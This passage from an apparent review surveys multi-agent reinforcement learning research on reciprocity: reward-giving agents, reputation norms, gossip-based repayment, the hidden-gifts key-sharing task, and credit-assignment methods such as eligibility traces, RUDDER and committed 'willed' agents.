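An agent that can give rewards to others can also exploit them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents both learned to cooperate. But when one was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. Not counting these rewards, the ordinary learner ended up with a payoff near −3, the worst in the game, and the agent giving rewards ended up near 0, the best.

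*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) considers another weakness, that payments can become outdated when rewards change. Agents that learn what to pay need time and experience to adjust. In a simpler method, agents exchange tokens of fixed value, but a token worth 1.5 no longer covers a cost that rises from 1 to 2.

### Reputation among learners

When the same parties rarely meet again, repayment has to come from others who know what the helper did. Geng and colleagues found that if donors see a recipient's reputation with probability $q$, $\gamma q$ must exceed $c/b$. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, donors need to see reputations more than 37% of the time.

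They derived this for image scoring, under which any refusal earns a bad reputation, and assumed that donors already refuse recipients with bad reputations. This assumption is important because when Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let 500 Q-learners decide for themselves how to treat partners with good and bad reputations, they all ended up defecting under image scoring. A likely reason is that a donor who refuses a bad recipient damages its own reputation. Agents that value their reputations would therefore help everyone, so a bad reputation would carry no penalty.

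In that experiment, random pairs played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's. Agents learned to cooperate selectively under two norms, stern judging and simple standing. Simple standing differs only in that helping someone with a bad reputation also earns a good reputation.

Even under these norms, cooperation depends on a tipping point. Suppose a share $d$ of the population helps only those in good standing and the rest help nobody. If a reputation lasts until the next round, a good one is worth $\gamma d b$ and an agent gives up $c$ to earn it, so with the numbers above, helping is worthwhile only if $d$ exceeds 37%. An agent that refuses keeps $c$ immediately, whatever the others do. Agents can therefore learn to refuse before enough others reward a good reputation, even though selective helping would be stable once it was common. Stern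 judging needed fewer selective helpers to reach the tipping point than simple standing did.

The learning rule affects the outcome of this race. Chiva Gil found that populations reached the tipping point more easily when updates were noisy and when agents effectively learned faster about situations they met often. For example, if an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 meets the same situation 20 times between updates and averages those experiences, its estimate moves 10% of the way to the target. If it applies them one after another, the estimate can move 88% of the way. Averaging also removes the noise that Geng and colleagues found useful for escaping defection. Smit and Santos's agents often failed to reach fair outcomes that were stable in theory, but Chiva Gil argues that reputation works better among learners than their results suggested.

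A central judge assigns every reputation in Chiva Gil's experiment, whereas in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reputations come from the agents themselves. They range from 0 to 1 and are visible to neighbours. The method also scales each agent's reward by its reputation, so a good reputation benefits the agent immediately as well as through later help.

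### Tracing a favour through gossip

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) use no intrinsic reward for helping. In their game, a donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient then sends a signal that becomes part of the donor's reputation, which later donors see. The effect of one gift therefore passes through several other agents before it reaches the giver, and it mixes with the effects of everything else the giver has done. In their experiments, standard learners came to treat everyone alike, often by giving almost nothing.

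Lin and colleagues' agent watches the others and builds its own model of how each of them gives and gossips. It then uses these models to calculate the effect of a small change in its giving. Suppose (with invented numbers) that giving 1 more unit raises the recipient's signal by 0.8, which raises the giver's reputation by 0.2, which leads each later donor to give 0.1 more. If every unit received is worth 3, the agent gains 0.3 from each later donor, and four donors bring it 1.2, more than the 1 it gave up. A learner without the models would have to detect these gains of 0.3 in rewards that vary for many other reasons.

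One test paired this learner with an agent that helped more when reputations were good and another that never helped. The learner had to decide how much to give and what signals to send. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought, while the standard methods failed. When each pair met only once in each role, so repayment could come only through reputation, the learner earned 79%.

These results are impressive for an agent with no intrinsic reward. Because the other agents followed fixed rules, the experiment shows that a newcomer can learn to earn repayment from a community that already repays, whereas Chiva Gil's populations had to learn to repay.

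### People and reputation in Cleanup

People also seem to need to know who has helped. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of five people played Cleanup. They kept the river clean when players could tell each other apart and track who had cleaned, but failed when everyone was anonymous.

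The researchers then built learning agents that behaved the same way. Each agent loses reward mainly when it has cleaned less than the others, and to a lesser extent when the others have cleaned much less than it has. This resembles inequity aversion applied to work instead of apples. The agents do not have to learn that a good reputation brings later benefits, because the penalty for a poor one is immediate.

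The agents compute this reward from information about who has cleaned, so anonymity was bound to weaken it. The more informative result is that both people and agents solved the problem by taking turns, although the game allows other solutions. Among Yang and colleagues' agents, which could reward each other, one agent instead did the cleaning and got almost none of the apples. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues do not claim that concern for reputation is the only possible explanation for what people did.

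### Hidden gifts

Sometimes people don't know who helped them. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free for someone who never learns of the favour. They named their test the Manitokan task after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for whoever came by next.

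Two agents move around a small grid with a door for each of them but only one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door. When both doors are open, each agent gets a further 1 and the episode ends. The first agent to open its door must therefore drop the key so that the other can find it and open the second door. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that picks up the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it.

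An agent loses nothing by dropping the key, because it has no further use for it once its door is open. The task therefore tests credit assignment without requiring sacrifice. Discounting isn't a serious obstacle either. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Malenfant and Richards used, a reward of 1 received 50 steps later is still worth 0.61, and it doesn't have to make up for any loss.

Even so, all nine algorithms tested, including several designed for teams, opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some learned to open their own doors and keep the key, while others stopped dropping the key and often failed to open even one door. All the algorithms had a form of memory, and finding a key and opening a door is easy for a single agent.

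Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Telling them their last action did help simple policy-gradient agents, which make actions more likely when good returns follow. These agents then opened both doors much more often than random agents, but the team algorithms still failed. So for this kind of help, the giver most needs to observe its own past behaviour.

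Even an agent that remembers dropping the key faces two problems. The collective reward comes only after the other agent has found and used the key, and early in training the other agent often doesn't know how. The value of dropping the key therefore changes as the other agent learns. Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the learning rule to account for this change. One version uses the other agent's policy, and a simpler one uses the agent's own policy instead, since both agents face the same problem.

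The simpler version gave the most consistent results. A method that directly models the other agent's learning reached similar typical success rates but varied more. The correction requires the agent to know which part of its reward is collective, and its derivation relies on strong assumptions, including that the episode succeeded. The experiments support the correction better than the proof does. When Malenfant and Richards reversed its sign, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it, so the correction does more than reduce noise.

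When policy-gradient agents also received a reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening their doors, the group's success rose faster. This is what one would expect if an immediate intrinsic reward solves the giver's credit problem. But the agents still struggled, perhaps because the recipient had to learn its part too. Penalising agents for holding on to the key backfired, because they learned to avoid the key altogether.

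### General methods for long delays

Several general methods connect rewards to much earlier actions, and the oldest is the eligibility trace. Each action leaves a trace that is multiplied at every step by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. When a reward arrives, the agent updates its estimate for each earlier action in proportion to that action's remaining trace. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.9, an action ten steps before the reward gets 12% of the full update, whereas basic Q-learning would give it nothing the first time the agent reached the reward.

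Eligibility traces solve only part of the problem, because they also credit everything the agent did between helping and being repaid, and they give those later actions more credit than the helping. They work if the agent is more likely to receive a return after helping than after not helping, and if there are enough trials for the difference to show. Six of the nine algorithms in the hidden-gifts experiments already used an equivalent technique with $\lambda$ set to 1, which passes rewards back as far as possible, and still failed.

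RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, moves the reward itself. A neural network reads the sequence of events so far and predicts the total return, $g_t$. The agent then learns from the change in that prediction:

$$r'_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If an agent has opened its own door and dropping the key raises its predicted return from 0.6 to 1.4, it receives 0.8 immediately. It receives the remaining 0.1 when the second door opens and its total return reaches 1.5. The changes in prediction add up to the original return, so a good predictor rewards the agent as promptly as an intrinsic reward would, without changing what is worth doing. For the same reason, RUDDER cannot make an agent help when the return is too small to make helping worthwhile. It also needs enough successful examples to train the predictor.

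Chia-Chun Hung and colleagues proposed value transport in the same year. Their agent stores past events in memory and learns which ones to recall. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier event, the method adds part of the value the agent now expects to the reward for that earlier step. For example, if an agent waiting for the second door to open recalls dropping the key, the method can reward the drop directly, without passing value back through every step in between. This works only if the agent stores the right event and recalls it at the right time.

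Malenfant and Richards suggest that a memory of this kind might help with hidden gifts, but they did not test it or RUDDER. A test on their task would not show whether either method can sustain help that requires a sacrifice, because an agent loses nothing by leaving the key. No published experiment seems to show this either. A simple first test would be a donation game with a long and variable delay before repayment.

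### Keeping to a course without recalculating

An agent can also commit itself to cooperation and stop checking whether it still expects to benefit. Huang, Ling and colleagues call this "will" in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026). A willed agent has a target and always takes the step that brings it closest to that target, even if its prospects change on the way.

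The test used a grid version of the stag hunt in which a hare was worth 1 and a stag could require more than two hunters. The comparison agents were rational planners. At every step, a planner inferred from the others' movements what they were hunting, simulated the likely outcomes and chose its prey again. Planners can give up on a joint hunt because each sees the others hesitate.

When a stag required only two hunters, willed agents, which commit to hunting stags, made the group worse off because planners could coordinate without them. When it required five or six, the group did better each time Huang and colleagues replaced a planner with a willed agent. The remaining planners could see where the willed agents were going and join them. In short episodes of moderate difficulty, groups did best when agents stayed committed about half the time and planned the rest. The most committed agents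 usually earned less than the others, so Huang and colleagues describe their will as a form of altruistic commitment.

In those experiments, the researchers chose the targets. In another experiment, each agent planned its own target and kept to it for a time. The table shows the group's normalised payoff when a stag required four hunters.

| How often the agent reconsiders | Stag worth 10 per required hunter | Stag worth 50 per required hunter |
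|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| Every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Never, after the first step | 0.510 | 0.782 |

Persistence therefore helped only when the prize was very large. With the smaller prize, agents that never reconsidered did clearly worse than those that reconsidered at every step.

The idea resembles Rachlin's account of altruism as self-control, in which people stop weighing each act separately. But Rachlin's altruist values the whole pattern of acts, whereas a willed agent doesn't recalculate. Such an agent needs to observe very little about repayment, because nothing it learns can change what it does.

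Whether others repay a committed cooperator depends on the game. In a stag hunt, they gain by joining it, so its persistence can lead them to repay it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they gain by exploiting it, and Huang and colleagues predict that everyone except the committed cooperators will defect.
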